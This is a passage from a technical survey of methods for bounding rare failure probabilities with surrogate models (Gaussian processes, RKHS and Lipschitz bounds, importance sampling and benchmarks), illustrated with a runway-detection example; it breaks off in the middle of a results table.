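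Even computing the variance of S requires knowing, for every pair of inputs, the probability that both fail. Computing the quantiles requires simulating whole functions from the fitted process. Bernard and Leduc (2019), in *Estimating a probability of failure with the convex order in computer experiments*, point out that this means inverting a covariance matrix over a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables. For a grid of a million inputs, the matrix has a trillion entries and takes up 8 terabytes.

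### Credible bounds without the full distribution

Markov's inequality gives an upper limit from the mean alone. S is never negative, so if it reached some value t with probability q, its mean would be at least qt. Hence

P(S ≥ t) ≤ E[S]/t.

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = 20 E[S]. A posterior mean of 1 in 100,000 therefore gives an upper limit of 2 in 10,000 with 95% credibility. No bound that uses only the mean can be lower, because S equals this value with probability 5% when the foggy approaches all fail together. For 99% credibility, the limit is 100 times the mean.

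Bernard and Leduc obtain a tighter limit by using p_n(x) at every input instead of only its average. They compare S with a simpler random variable, R. To define R, they draw a single number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and let the system fail at every input where p_n(x) > U. R is the total operating probability of those inputs. Each input still fails with probability p_n(x), so R has the same mean as S. But because the same U applies at every input, inputs fail together as often as their individual probabilities allow. Two inputs x and x′ both fail with probability min(p_n(x), p_n(x′)), which is the largest joint probability possible.

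R is therefore at least as variable as S. Bernard and Leduc prove the stronger statement that

E[φ(S)] ≤ E[φ(R)] for every convex function φ,

a relation known as the convex order. It leads to a bound in two steps. The 95% quantile of S is at most the average of S over its worst 5% of cases. That average equals the smallest value, over all t, of t + E[max(S − t, 0)]/0.05. Since max(S − t, 0) is a convex function of S, replacing S with R can only raise the result. For R the average has a simple form, which gives the upper limit

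∫ min(1, p_n(x)/0.05) π(x) dx.

The Markov bound multiplies every p_n(x) by 20. The new bound does the same but caps the result at 1, since no input can contribute more than its whole operating probability. Suppose the posterior mean is 1 in 100,000, with nine tenths of it from inputs that are certain to fail and the rest from inputs whose chance of failing is below 5%. The certain failures contribute 0.9 in 100,000 to the new bound and the doubtful inputs contribute 2 in 100,000, for a total of 2.9 in 100,000, compared with 20 in 100,000 under the Markov bound. In the fog example, where no chance exceeds 5%, the two bounds are equal. The new bound improves on Markov's once active sampling has identified most of the failure region.

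On a test function of one variable with failure probability p = 0.0464, 30 runs chosen by Bernard and Leduc's method gave a 95% interval from 0.0461 to 0.0466. Thirty evenly spread runs gave an interval from 0.0435 to 0.0516. The Markov interval ran from 0 to 1.

Bernard and Leduc also applied the method to a duplexer at the chip manufacturer STMicroelectronics. A duplexer is a filter that separates the frequency bands of a mobile-phone signal. The thicknesses of four layers vary in production, and a part is defective if any of 12 responses breaks its limit. They had estimated the defect rate at 6.7% from a thousand random simulations, with a reported confidence interval of 4.5% to 8.8%. The new method gave a posterior mean of 6.9% using 50 initial simulations and 150 added ones.

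The credible interval was less successful. The paper gives it as 0.13% to 1.9%, which must be a misprint, because the upper limit can never be below the posterior mean. Bernard and Leduc call the intervals in this trial uninformative and suspect that the kernel did not suit at least one of the responses. In a second trial the interval widened as they added simulations, and they suspect the cause was the single length scale they had used for all four thicknesses. When they also fitted the slopes of the responses, which the simulator can compute, the interval lay inside the Monte Carlo interval from the 50th simulation onwards. The case shows how much the interval depends on the kernel, but it does not test the method at small p, because a 7% defect rate is not rare.

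The convex order holds for any prior, including a wrong one. The two bounds allow for uncertainty about which inputs fail together, but not for an error in the kernel. In the runway example, increasing the length scale from 1 mile to 10 cut the chance of failure at the midpoint by a factor of nearly 300, while Markov's bound, the more cautious of the two, multiplies the posterior mean by only 20.

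### Error bands for a fixed function

A trained detector is one fixed function, and nobody drew it from a Gaussian process. Theorems for this case assign probability only to the noise in the tests. They use the prediction m(x) and standard deviation s(x) as before, and establish a band

|g(x) − m(x)| ≤ β s(x) for every input x,

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If g lies inside the band, the system can fail only where the lower edge m(x) − β s(x) is zero or less. So

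p ≤ ∫ 1[m(x) ≤ β s(x)] π(x) dx,

and this is a confidence bound at level 1 − δ. It counts every undecided input as a failure. The band has to hold at all inputs at once, because a surrogate with a small average error can still get the failure probability badly wrong. It also needs a real-valued margin.

The difficulty is choosing β. Every kernel has an associated set of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and assigns each of them a norm ‖g‖ that measures how large and how rough the function is relative to the kernel. For the exponential kernel of the runway example, with σ = 1 and distances between a and b, the norm has an explicit formula:

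‖g‖² = ½ [ g(a)² + g(b)² + ∫ (ℓ g′(x)² + g(x)²/ℓ) dx ].

Abrupt changes in the margin increase the norm because it includes the squared slope g′(x)². With ℓ = 1 mile, a margin of 1 at every distance from 1 to 3 miles has a norm of 1.41. If the margin instead falls to zero at 2 miles, in a V-shaped dip that reaches 0.1 mile to either side, the norm is 3.5. If the dip reaches only 0.01 mile, the norm is 10.1. Assuming an upper limit B on the norm therefore amounts to assuming that there are no very narrow failure regions.

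For tests without noise, a classical result, which Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, restate, gives

β = √(B² − ‖m‖²).

Here ‖m‖ is the norm of the prediction, which is the smallest norm of any function that fits the results. In the runway example, with passes at 1 and 3 miles, ‖m‖ is 1.33. At 2 miles, the predicted margin is 0.648 and the standard deviation is 0.873. With B = 1.4, β is 0.45 and the lower edge of the band is 0.26, so the detector is certain to pass there. With B = 2, β is 1.50 and the lower edge is −0.66, so it may fail. The conclusion changes at B = 1.52. The test results show only that the true margin function's norm is at least 1.33.

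Noisy tests need an extra term. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, gave a version of β that a tester can compute from the data, where earlier versions were too large or too hard to evaluate. In the slightly improved form that Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, derive from an earlier thesis, it is

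β = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K/λ) − 2 ln δ).

Here R limits the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance used in the fit, and K is the table of kernel values for each pair of tested inputs. The band then holds for all inputs and all numbers of tests at once, even if the tester picked each input after seeing earlier results. It therefore suits active sampling, where the tester also decides when to stop. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) extends such bands to many other kinds of noise, but the width of the bands still includes B times a standard deviation.

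### What happens when the kernel or β is wrong

Fiedler and colleagues (2021) tested how a wrong length scale affects the band. They generated 50 functions and simulated 10,000 data sets from each, with 50 noisy observations per set. With the correct kernel, β was between 4 and 5, and the band contained the true function every time.

It also did so when the true length scale was 0.5 and the Gaussian process used 0.2. A length scale that is too short is safer than one that is too long, because it admits rougher functions. According to the paper, the guarantee then holds unchanged. However, B must be at least as large as the norm under the kernel in use, which can be larger than the norm under the true kernel. For example, the constant margin of 1 has norm 1.41 at a length scale of 1 mile and 3.3 at 0.1 mile.

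With the lengths reversed, so that functions with a length scale of 0.2 met a Gaussian process with 0.5, the band missed some functions more often than the theorem allows:

| Permitted failure rate δ | Functions that exceeded it, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2 |
| 1% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 12 |
| 0.01% | 13 |

The outcome depended on how Fiedler and colleagues generated the functions. When they used the more common method, building them as weighted sums of kernel functions, no function exceeded its permitted rate, so a benchmark of that kind would not have revealed the problem. They also derived a wider band that allows for a limited error in the kernel, and it contained every function in every repetition. But its average width was about 95, whereas a function with norm 2, like the one they plot, stays between −2 and 2.

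Many engineers avoid the calculation and set β to a constant. The 2024 paper examines this practice in SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes machines such as robots by trying different settings in turn. SafeOpt is supposed to try only settings whose performance stays above a safety threshold even at the lower edge of the band. According to Fiedler and colleagues, every implementation they know of replaces the theoretical β with a rule of thumb, often 2, 3 or 4. AK-MCS effectively sets β to 2, since it stops at U = 2, when the band m(x) ± 2s(x) excludes zero at every pool point.

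The experiment ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 generated functions with norm 10. A run violated safety if it tried any setting where the function's value was below the threshold. With β = 2, this happened in 2,862 of the 10,000 runs on the worst function, and in about 4% of runs on average over all the functions.

| How the experimenters set β | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that could not start exploring |
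|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
| From a norm bound of 2.5, too low | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| From the true norm, 10 | 0 | 0 | 30.40% |
| From a norm bound of 20, too high | 0 | 0 | 68.34% |

The calculated values used δ = 1%. A confidence bound must hold for each function separately. With the norm bound of 2.5, the violation rate was below 1% on average, but 13 times the permitted level on the worst function. A large norm bound restores safety, but with B = 20, two thirds of the runs found no new setting to try. In failure estimation, a large B would leave most inputs undecided and push the upper bound on p towards 1.

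### Can anyone know the norm?

In 2021, Fiedler and colleagues hoped that engineers could work out B from knowledge of their field, but left the method for future work. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that this is at present impossible with the usual kinds of engineering knowledge. The 2024 paper gives the detailed argument. Mathematicians can express the norm in many ways, for instance as a limit over ever finer grids or as an integral that penalises high frequencies. The grid formulas give only lower bounds on the norm when applied to finite data, and the others help with intuition but do not yield a number. An engineer may know how fast a temperature can rise or how far an arm can bend, but nobody has found a general way to convert such facts into B. The engineer also cannot just choose a very cautious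 value, because it is unclear which values are cautious.

The exponential kernel in one dimension is a partial exception, since the formula above turns limits on the margin and its slope into a limit on the norm. With several variables and smoother kernels, the norm involves higher derivatives, which engineers know much less about. Some ordinary functions have an infinite norm under smoother kernels. For example, the function |x| has norm 1.53 under the exponential kernel on the interval from −1 to 1. Its crease makes the norm infinite under the smoother kernels that Wenzel and colleagues tested, and the four-branch function has creases too.

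Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, propose a way to estimate B from test results. They generate many random functions that fit the results, compute their norms and choose B near the top of the list. They prove that B exceeds the true norm with high probability, assuming the true norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. That assumption is another form of prior, and a detector with one narrow failure region could have a much larger norm than any of the random functions.

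Wenzel and colleagues rely on smoothness instead. As tests fill a grid more densely, the norm of the prediction rises towards the true norm, and they prove how fast the gap closes for sufficiently smooth functions. They fit this rate to the norms from a series of grids and extrapolate to estimate an upper bound on the true norm. In 15 of the 16 cases where they knew the true norm, the estimated bound was at least as large as the true value; in the other, it was 0.002% too low.

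These are very good results, but the method needs noise-free tests on a dense grid. In two dimensions, Wenzel and colleagues used up to 6,561 points, about 50 times as many runs as AK-MCS needed on the four-branch function. They describe the algorithms as partly heuristic because the proof is about the limit of infinitely many points. A failure region that fits between the grid points would not change the estimate.

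### Unknown length scales

The tester usually estimates the length scale from the same few results, typically by maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes those results most probable. This works badly in the runway example. With σ fixed at 1, the two equal margins are 2.4 times as probable under a length scale of 10 miles as under 1 mile, and the likelihood keeps growing as the length scale increases. As the fitted length scale grew, the predicted probability of a pass at 2 miles would approach 1.

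Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, start with a prior distribution over the length scales, update it with the results, and find a range that contains the true values with probability 1 − δ. Their band uses the standard deviation for the shortest length scales in that range, multiplied by a factor large enough to cover all the others. If the band for known length scales fails with probability at most ρ, the new one holds with probability at least (1 − δ)(1 − ρ).

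The factor in the theorem is so large that Capone and colleagues replaced it with a constant in their experiments. The constant gives a band of about 1.4 standard deviations, so the experiments test the choice of length scales, not the guarantee. On 850 measurements from a robot arm with 21 input variables, 8% of new observations fell outside their band, compared with 98% for a standard Gaussian process with the same constant. On Boston house prices, with 450 training points, the figures were 35% and 48%.

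This approach gives a credible bound without requiring a known length scale, but it assumes that g is a draw from a Gaussian process of the chosen type and that the prior over length scales is right. Capone and colleagues say there is no direct counterpart for a fixed function, and consider this an advantage of the Bayesian approach. With few tests, the prior over length scales largely determines the range, because short and long length scales often fit the results about equally well.

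### Lipschitz bounds instead of norm bounds

Fiedler and colleagues propose replacing the norm with a Lipschitz constant, which engineers already use. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its value never changes by more than L per unit of distance. If a noise-free test at x gives a margin y, the margin at any other input x′ is at least y − L|x − x′|. Noise of at most E lowers this limit by E. In the runway example, an L below 1 per mile rules out a failure anywhere between the two passes, whatever the kernel.

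Fiedler and colleagues rebuilt SafeOpt on this principle. Their version still uses the Gaussian process to choose which setting to try, but it uses the Lipschitz limit to judge whether that setting is safe, so a poor kernel can slow the search but not make it unsafe. In the same experiment as before, the new version had no violations, and only 0.018% of runs could not start exploring. But they had calculated L from the true functions and added 10%. The experiment therefore confirms that the method is safe when L is right, but does not show that anyone can find L for an unknown system.

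*Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function* (Bernard, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) uses the same assumption to bound p directly. Its algorithm scales the d input variables to a unit cube and tests the centre. In a cube with sides of length h, no input differs from the centre by more than h/2 in any variable. If the margin at the centre is above Lh/2, the whole cube is safe, and if it is below −Lh/2, the whole cube fails. Otherwise the algorithm splits the cube into 2^d smaller ones and tests each of their centres. The operating probability of the failing cubes is a lower bound on p, and adding the probability of the undecided cubes gives an upper bound. If L is right, both bounds are certain, apart from any sampling error in the cubes' operating probabilities, which can be reduced without further tests.

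The drawback is the number of tests required. If g is not too flat near the failure boundary, the gap between the bounds shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d − 1)) for two or more variables. Bernard and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate under the same assumptions. Halving the gap takes twice as many tests with two variables, 16 times as many with five and 512 times as many with ten. Even in the most favourable case, their formula guarantees a gap of 1 in 100,000 only after 800,000 tests with two variables and 640 billion with three. An actual run may need fewer. By comparison, about 300,000 random tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 1 in 100,000, for any number of variables and without knowing L.

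A Lipschitz constant L is easier to discuss than a norm. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving it from physics or detailed simulations, which is often realistic for a loaded beam. Test results alone cannot supply it because they give only a lower bound on L. The two equal margins in the runway example, for instance, are compatible with any value. A single L must also be large enough for the steepest change in the margin anywhere in the operating conditions, even if the margin changes slowly nearly everywhere else.

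## Bounds that do not rest on the surrogate being right

A tester who cannot justify a kernel, a norm or a Lipschitz constant can still use the surrogate to decide where to test, and base the bound on the outcomes of real tests. A poor surrogate then makes the bound looser, but not false. This approach takes more tests than trusting the surrogate would, and bounding failures in places that nobody suspects takes at least as many tests as random testing.

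### Why an accurate surrogate can give a wrong failure probability

The usual practice is to fit the surrogate, check that its average error is small, and count the failures it predicts. *Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models* (Li and Xiu, 2010) showed that this count can be wrong however small the average error is, because a tiny error can change the sign of a margin that is close to zero.

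Suppose 1% of approaches to a runway are hazy, and a detector has a margin of +0.01 in haze and +1 in clear air, so it never fails. A surrogate that predicts −0.01 in haze and is exact elsewhere has an average error of only 0.0002, but it puts the failure probability at 1%. A surrogate with the same average error can also miss real failures. If the true margin is −1 on one approach in 10,000 and +1 on all others, a surrogate that predicts +1 everywhere is off by 0.0002 on average and predicts no failures.

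Li and Xiu's own examples are more extreme. They count a failure when the margin g is below zero, and consider a system whose margin is zero everywhere, so it never fails. A surrogate with the constant value −1/N gets arbitrarily close to this margin as N grows, yet it always predicts failure on every input. Such examples need a margin of exactly zero on a substantial share of inputs. If the probability of a margin of exactly zero is zero, the predicted failure probability converges to the true one as the average error vanishes. But a tester has one surrogate with a fixed error, so mistakes like those in the runway examples remain possible.

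Their repair is a hybrid that runs the real system wherever the surrogate's prediction ĝ is close to zero:

1. Draw many inputs from the operating distribution and compute ĝ at each.
2. Where |ĝ| is above a threshold γ, accept the sign of ĝ.
3. Where |ĝ| is at most γ, run the real system and use its outcome.
4. Divide the total number of failures by the number of inputs.

Outside this buffer zone, the surrogate can have the wrong sign only if its error exceeds γ. By Markov's inequality, the share of inputs with such an error is at most E/γ, where E is the average absolute error. Setting γ = E/ε therefore limits the error in the failure probability to ε, apart from sampling error. Li and Xiu prove the same result for other averages, such as the root-mean-square error.

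In the haze example, a threshold of 0.02 is enough. The tester runs the real system on the hazy 1% of inputs and finds that they all pass. With the missed failure region, the surrogate predicts +1 everywhere, so any threshold below 1 triggers no real runs. A tester who knew E could still use the theorem. To limit the error to 1 in 100,000 with E = 0.0002, the threshold γ would have to be 20, which puts every input in the buffer zone and turns the method into plain Monte Carlo. But all of E comes from the region that nobody has found, so the tester cannot know it.

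Li and Xiu acknowledge that testers rarely know the surrogate's error. Their practical version runs the real system on the inputs in order of increasing |ĝ|, in batches of 100, until a batch leaves the estimate unchanged. They tested it on a decay equation with one random coefficient, where a million random samples gave p = 0.00356. With a polynomial surrogate of degree 11, 300 real runs reproduced this value exactly. With degree 5, the procedure stopped after 1,000 runs with an error of 0.0025, or 70% of the true value. It stopped because the real runs in the last batch matched the surrogate's predictions, but the surrogate was still wrong for inputs further from its predicted boundary.

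Later versions try to reduce the number of real runs. Li and Stinis (2015), in *Efficient failure probability calculation through mesh refinement*, divide the input space into cells and fit a low-degree polynomial in each, which gives a more accurate surrogate to start from. Gaymann, Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of Local and Global Surrogates for Failure Probability Estimation*, point out that a cautious buffer zone requires many real runs and that the batch procedure can end up close to plain Monte Carlo. They fit local surrogates inside the buffer zone so that they don't have to run the real system on every input there. This reduces the number of real runs, but the estimate again depends on a surrogate having the right sign near the boundary.

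### An upper bound from monotonicity

Importance sampling uses real outcomes, but the results may give no warning of a missed failure region, as with the detector that also failed in clear air. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a theorem about such hidden underestimates. For example, suppose a single input x is standard normal, with failures at x ≥ 4 and at x ≤ −3.6. A tester who knows only about the failures at x ≥ 4 draws tests from a normal distribution centred at 4. The estimate settles at 0.000032, the probability of x ≥ 4, with a small error bar. The true failure probability is 0.00019, about six times as high. A test lands at or below −3.6 only about once in 70 trillion draws, and its weight would be at least 5 billion.

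Their method, Deep-PrAE, avoids such underestimates by assuming that the failure regions are orthogonally monotone, meaning that once the system fails, making any input variable more extreme never makes it pass. For the runway detector, this would mean that if the network misses the runway at a given distance and fog density, it also misses it from farther away or in thicker fog.

Under this assumption, one passed test rules out failures throughout a box of inputs. A pass at 3 miles in thin fog rules out failure at any shorter distance in the same or thinner fog, including the possible failure at 2 miles that worried the tester earlier. The region outside these boxes contains every real failure, so its operating probability is an upper bound on p.

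The tester can estimate that probability without further runs, but it may be so small that the estimate needs importance sampling. This requires a sampling peak at every dominating point, the most probable failure point in each part of the outer region. The jagged edge of the boxes creates far too many of these points. Arief and colleagues therefore train a neural network on the test results and adjust its threshold until every input it classifies as safe lies inside a cleared box. In a car-following simulation with 15 random inputs, this reduced the number of dominating points from 5,644 to 42. A badly trained network loosens the bound, but the bound stays valid as long as the failure regions are monotone.

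In experiments on a two-variable problem with two dominating points and failure probabilities as low as about 10⁻²⁴, Deep-PrAE's upper and lower bounds always enclosed the true value. A simpler importance-sampling method found only one of the two points, and its estimates were about 50% too low even though its reported relative error was mostly below 5%. Subset simulation's estimates were 30% to 40% too low.

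*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory from normal inputs to many other distributions but keeps the monotonicity assumption. The 2020 paper states that the method gives no guarantee without this assumption, and suggests learning a transformation of the inputs that would make the failures monotone. The assumption suits car-following, where harder braking by the lead car rarely makes the following car safer. An image model can easily violate it, for instance if low sun washes out the runway markings at one viewing angle but not at steeper or shallower ones.

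*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gave up the guarantee for accuracy. The researchers tested a traffic-sign classifier on 32-by-32-pixel images with added random noise and put its misclassification rate at about 2 in a million. The Deep-PrAE bound was 14 times too high, and a version that collected its training tests in stages was 9.5 times too high. The researchers argue that bounds this loose help little in comparing two car designs with similar failure rates. Their new estimator, Deep IS, drops the outer region and counts real failures. It came within 2% of the reference value and needed about 419,000 tests for a 10% error, compared with 18 million for random testing.

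The 2% figure is weak evidence. According to the paper, its reference values come from a million random samples, which would contain only about two failures at this rate. The researchers also stopped searching for dominating points after 72 hours, when they had found 100 and expected far more. By their own earlier theorem, missing dominating points leads to hidden underestimates.

### Defensive importance sampling

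Testers can avoid assuming anything about the shape of the failure regions by keeping some tests random. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses such tests in a method that produces a confidence bound. DNV's workflow for industry comes from the same work. The method starts with a set of initial conditions from which a simplified model predicts that a controlled vehicle will stay safe. The tester wants to know how often the vehicle fails from these conditions in a more realistic simulator, which returns only pass or fail.

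The surrogate is a Gaussian process fitted to results coded as 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure, with the predicted boundary at 0.5. Some of its tests are uniformly random, to keep exploring. The others go where

|m(x) − 0.5| − κ s(x)

is lowest. This is the straddle score with its sign reversed, and the constant κ controls how much uncertainty counts. Once this search is over, the tester encloses the inputs predicted to fail in a polytope, a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions. Dietrich and colleagues call this the failure-prone set. It may include many inputs that pass, and it may leave out some that fail.

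The tests that count towards the bound are new ones, from a mixture of two distributions:

q(x) = α q_F(x) + (1 − α) π(x).

Here q_F is uniform over the failure-prone set, π is the operating distribution, and α is the share of targeted tests. Statisticians call q a defensive mixture. Since q(x) is at least (1 − α)π(x), the weight of a test, π(x)/q(x), is at most 1/(1 − α). With half the tests targeted, no weight exceeds 2, compared with the weights of 5 billion in the example above. A failure that the surrogate missed has the maximum weight, so it raises the estimate noticeably but does not dominate it.

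Let Z be the weight of a test if it fails and 0 if it passes. The average of Z over many tests is the failure probability. The exact binomial bound does not apply, because Z takes more than two values. Dietrich and colleagues instead use an empirical Bernstein inequality, which Maurer and Pontil proved in 2009 for variables between 0 and 1. Dividing Z by its cap brings it into that range. Scaling the result back gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

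p ≤ Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/N) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(N − 1)(1 − α)),

where Z̄ and V are the mean and the sample variance of Z over N tests. The square root shrinks if the surrogate has found the failures, because the failing tests then have small and similar weights. The last term depends only on N, δ and α. It allows for failures that are too rare to have appeared in the sample.

This is a true confidence bound for any system and any surrogate. It requires the tester to fix the failure-prone set and N before drawing the tests, to draw them independently, and to know the operating density well enough to compute the weights. DNV adds that the simulator has to reflect the real system well enough and that the operating distribution has to be appropriate; the bound does not account for errors in either.

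Dietrich and colleagues tried the method on a car braking behind another car. They computed the supposedly safe set assuming braking at 8 m/s² and then simulated braking at 3 m/s², so collisions occurred in a thin strip along the edge of the set. A hundred million random samples gave a failure probability of 0.00845. The gap between the new bound and this value shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, while the gap for the binomial bound from random testing shrank in proportion to 1/√N. The choice of α made almost no difference.

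Dietrich and colleagues derive the 1/N rate for a proposal that matches the failure region perfectly, in which case V goes to zero. A defensive mixture always leaves some variance, so the rate does not last indefinitely. For the braking example with α = 0.5 and 95% confidence, the square-root term exceeds the term added to it after about 570,000 tests, even with a perfect surrogate.

The gain was smaller for a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, which had to be above 0.92 metres within the first second and then stay there, without ever exceeding 1.5 metres. The failures occurred at low altitude and were scattered across the other variables, and the failure-prone set missed some of them. With a million tests, α = 0.15 and δ = one in a million, the results were:

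| Method | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Reference value from 100 million random samples | 0.0137 |
| New upper bound | 0.0138 |
| Binomial upper bound from random testing | 0.0143 |

The new bound is 3.5% lower than the binomial bound. A better surrogate would not have helped, since the formula gives about 0.0139 on average at these settings even with a perfect surrogate. Random testing was already precise here because a million tests contain about 13,700 failures.

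In both experiments the system failed about once in a hundred tests, so neither shows how the bound behaves when failures are rare, but we can work that out from the formula.

### What a missed failure region costs

Suppose the surrogate has missed a failure region with operating probability p, and the targeted distribution never samples there. A test can reach the region only if it comes from the operating distribution, which has probability 1 − α, and then lands in the region, which has probability p. The chance that all N tests miss it is

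(1 − (1 − α)p)^N ≈ exp(−(1 − α)pN).

Setting this equal to δ gives the number of tests needed to rule the region out:

N = ln(1/δ) / ((1 − α)p).

For p = 1 in 10,000, α = 0.5 and 95% confidence, this is about 60,000 tests, compared with about 30,000 for random testing. Targeting half of the tests doubles the number required because the targeted tests provide no information about the missed region.

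A better inequality cannot change this. With fewer than 60,000 tests, a system that fails only in the missed region has more than a 5% chance of passing them all, so no 95% confidence bound can go below 1 in 10,000 when every test passes.

The Bernstein bound needs even more tests. If no test fails, Z̄ and V are both zero and only the last term remains. At 95% confidence with α = 0.5 it equals 17.2/(N − 1), which drops to 1 in 10,000 after about 172,000 tests. A sharper inequality might bring the number of tests closer to 60,000, but no lower.

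A perfect surrogate does not change the bounds much. Suppose p is 100 in a million, and the surrogate has found every failure and samples them in proportion to how often they occur in use. The table shows the 95% upper bounds, in failures per million, when the results match their expected values. It does not count the tests used to train the surrogate.

| Number of tests | Random testing, binomial bound | Half of the tests targeted, Bernstein bound |
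|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 258 | 675 |
| 100,000 | 170 | 273 |
| 1,000,000 | 118 | 117 |
| 10,000,000 | 105 | 102 |

The targeted design catches up with random testing only after a million tests, when random testing would have found about 100 failures. The crossover also comes at around 100 failures for other small failure probabilities, and by then random testing already measures p to within 10%.

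For the estimate, however, the targeted design with the same perfect surrogate reaches a relative error of 10% after about 100 tests, while random testing needs a million. The surrogate reduces the number of tests needed to measure the failures it has found, but not the number needed to rule out failures it has missed, because only random tests can do that.

A tester who needs both an estimate and a bound should therefore keep α small. With α = 1%, ruling out a missed region of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,300 tests, 1% more than random testing. About 300 of these are targeted, which is enough to measure the known failures to within about 6% if the surrogate is good. Renganathan and Booth target most of their tests, which makes sense for an estimate. But even if their random share stayed at its initial 30%, ruling out the same region would take about 100,000 tests, and it takes more because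 that share shrinks.

Fewer random tests are needed if part of the input space is proved, not just predicted, to be free of failures. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines random tests of software with symbolic reasoning that proves the program correct on some of its inputs. If the remaining inputs have a total probability of w, the tester needs to sample only those, and if all n tests pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3w/n. A bound of one in a billion takes 3 billion random tests without a proof, but only 3,000 if w is one in a million. The method also uses a bound that stays valid if the tester stops early, which requires somewhat more tests. The formula of Dietrich and colleagues holds only for an N chosen in advance.

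A valid Lipschitz constant can justify leaving a set of inputs untested, but a Gaussian process that predicts a large margin over those inputs does not, however small its standard deviation.

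## Benchmarks where the true answer is known

A formula takes almost no time to evaluate, so researchers can compute its failure probability nearly exactly by drawing up to a billion random inputs. They can then limit a surrogate method to a small number of evaluations, as if each one were slow, and compare its estimate with the known value. This comparison reveals errors that someone testing a real system could not see, such as a failure region that the method never found.

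### The 2021 comparison of 39 methods

Moustapha and colleagues split active sampling into four interchangeable parts: the surrogate, the algorithm that computes the failure probability from it, the learning function and the stopping rule. They combined common choices for each part into 39 methods and ran every method on 20 problems, repeating nearly all the runs 15 times. The problems had 2 to 100 input variables and failure probabilities from 3 in 100 down to about 1 in 8 million. Two were finite-element models of a transmission tower, and most of the others were formulas.

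They ranked the methods by the number of runs, by the error and by the product of the two. They measured the error on the reliability index, −Φ⁻¹(p), which is 3 for a failure probability p of 0.00135 and 5 for p = 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. An estimate could have a 5% error in the index and still count as accurate in the ranking by number of runs. Such an estimate can be 40% below the true failure probability at an index of 3, and 73% below at an index of 5.

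No method was best on every problem. The most accurate overall combined subset simulation, the U score and PC-Kriging, a Gaussian process whose mean is a polynomial fitted to the results. It stopped only when the estimate was stable and its uncertainty band was narrow. The most efficient method also used PC-Kriging and subset simulation, but it replaced the U score with expected feasibility and required only a stable estimate to stop. In 69% of cases it needed at most twice as many runs as whichever sufficiently accurate method used the fewest.

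The plain Gaussian process with a constant mean became less accurate from 20 variables upwards, while the accuracy of PC-Kriging hardly changed. Expected feasibility also performed considerably worse with more variables. With many variables, the standard deviation barely shrinks as results are added, so a stopping rule that depends on it shrinking may use up the whole budget. Nearly every method was less accurate when the failure probability was very small.

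One of the hardest problems had four separate failure regions and a failure probability of 7.8 × 10⁻⁷. Importance sampling around a single failure point could not solve it even with the true function in place of the surrogate, and neither could Monte Carlo with ten million points. From results like these, Moustapha and colleagues concluded that the surrogate was never the main reason a method failed.

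They also entered their most accurate combination in a blind challenge that the Dutch research organisation TNO ran in 2019. Entrants submitted inputs to a server and saw only the results. Nine groups took part, and the PC-Kriging method was the most accurate and efficient on 24 of 27 problems. This is better evidence than the benchmark they assembled themselves, although 11 of its 20 problems also came from TNO.

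Later tests have qualified the ranking. *A surrogate-based approach to accelerate the design and build phases* (2025) compared surrogates on a concrete bridge with a known failure probability of 0.067. Active sampling was more accurate and needed fewer simulations with a plain Gaussian process than with PC-Kriging. This is only one problem, and its failures are not rare. A larger 2026 study challenged the conclusion that the surrogate is never the main cause of failure.

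### Failure regions that the surrogate never learned

New methods usually change several parts of active sampling at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement. Wei-Chang Yeh's *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis* (November 2026) isolates one part, the search for the next test. For each random seed, all methods had the same pool, initial design, stopping rule and type of Gaussian process. The study comprised 4,590 runs on eleven problems with 2 to 100 variables. Yeh fixed the hypotheses and statistical tests in a timestamped internal protocol about 33 hours before the main runs began, and recorded 13 later amendments.

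The results did not support the main hypothesis, which concerned a hybrid of swarm search and gradient search. The hybrid was more accurate than its competitors in 6 of 110 comparisons, less accurate in 40, and not significantly different in the other 64.

A secondary hypothesis concerned series systems with four failure regions. Yeh counts a region as learned if the final estimate of its probability is between half and twice the true value. A gradient search restarted from ten points left at least one region unlearned in 59 of 60 runs on three systems with 2 or 20 variables. Three other methods, including AK-MCS, did so in 9 of 180 runs. The comparison was planned, but Yeh settled the definition of "learned" after seeing pre-tests of the gradient search.

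The gradient search scored each input by its operating density times the chance of a wrong sign, and looked for the highest score. Most of its restarts probably climbed towards the same failure point. With a plain swarm search on the same score, the surrogate usually learned all four regions, so the score alone does not explain the result. A more thorough search for the highest-scoring input can therefore give a worse estimate of p.

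The next table groups all the runs on series systems by whether they learned every region.

| Variables and tests per round | All regions learned? | Runs | Accepted by the stopping rule | Median estimate ÷ true value | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
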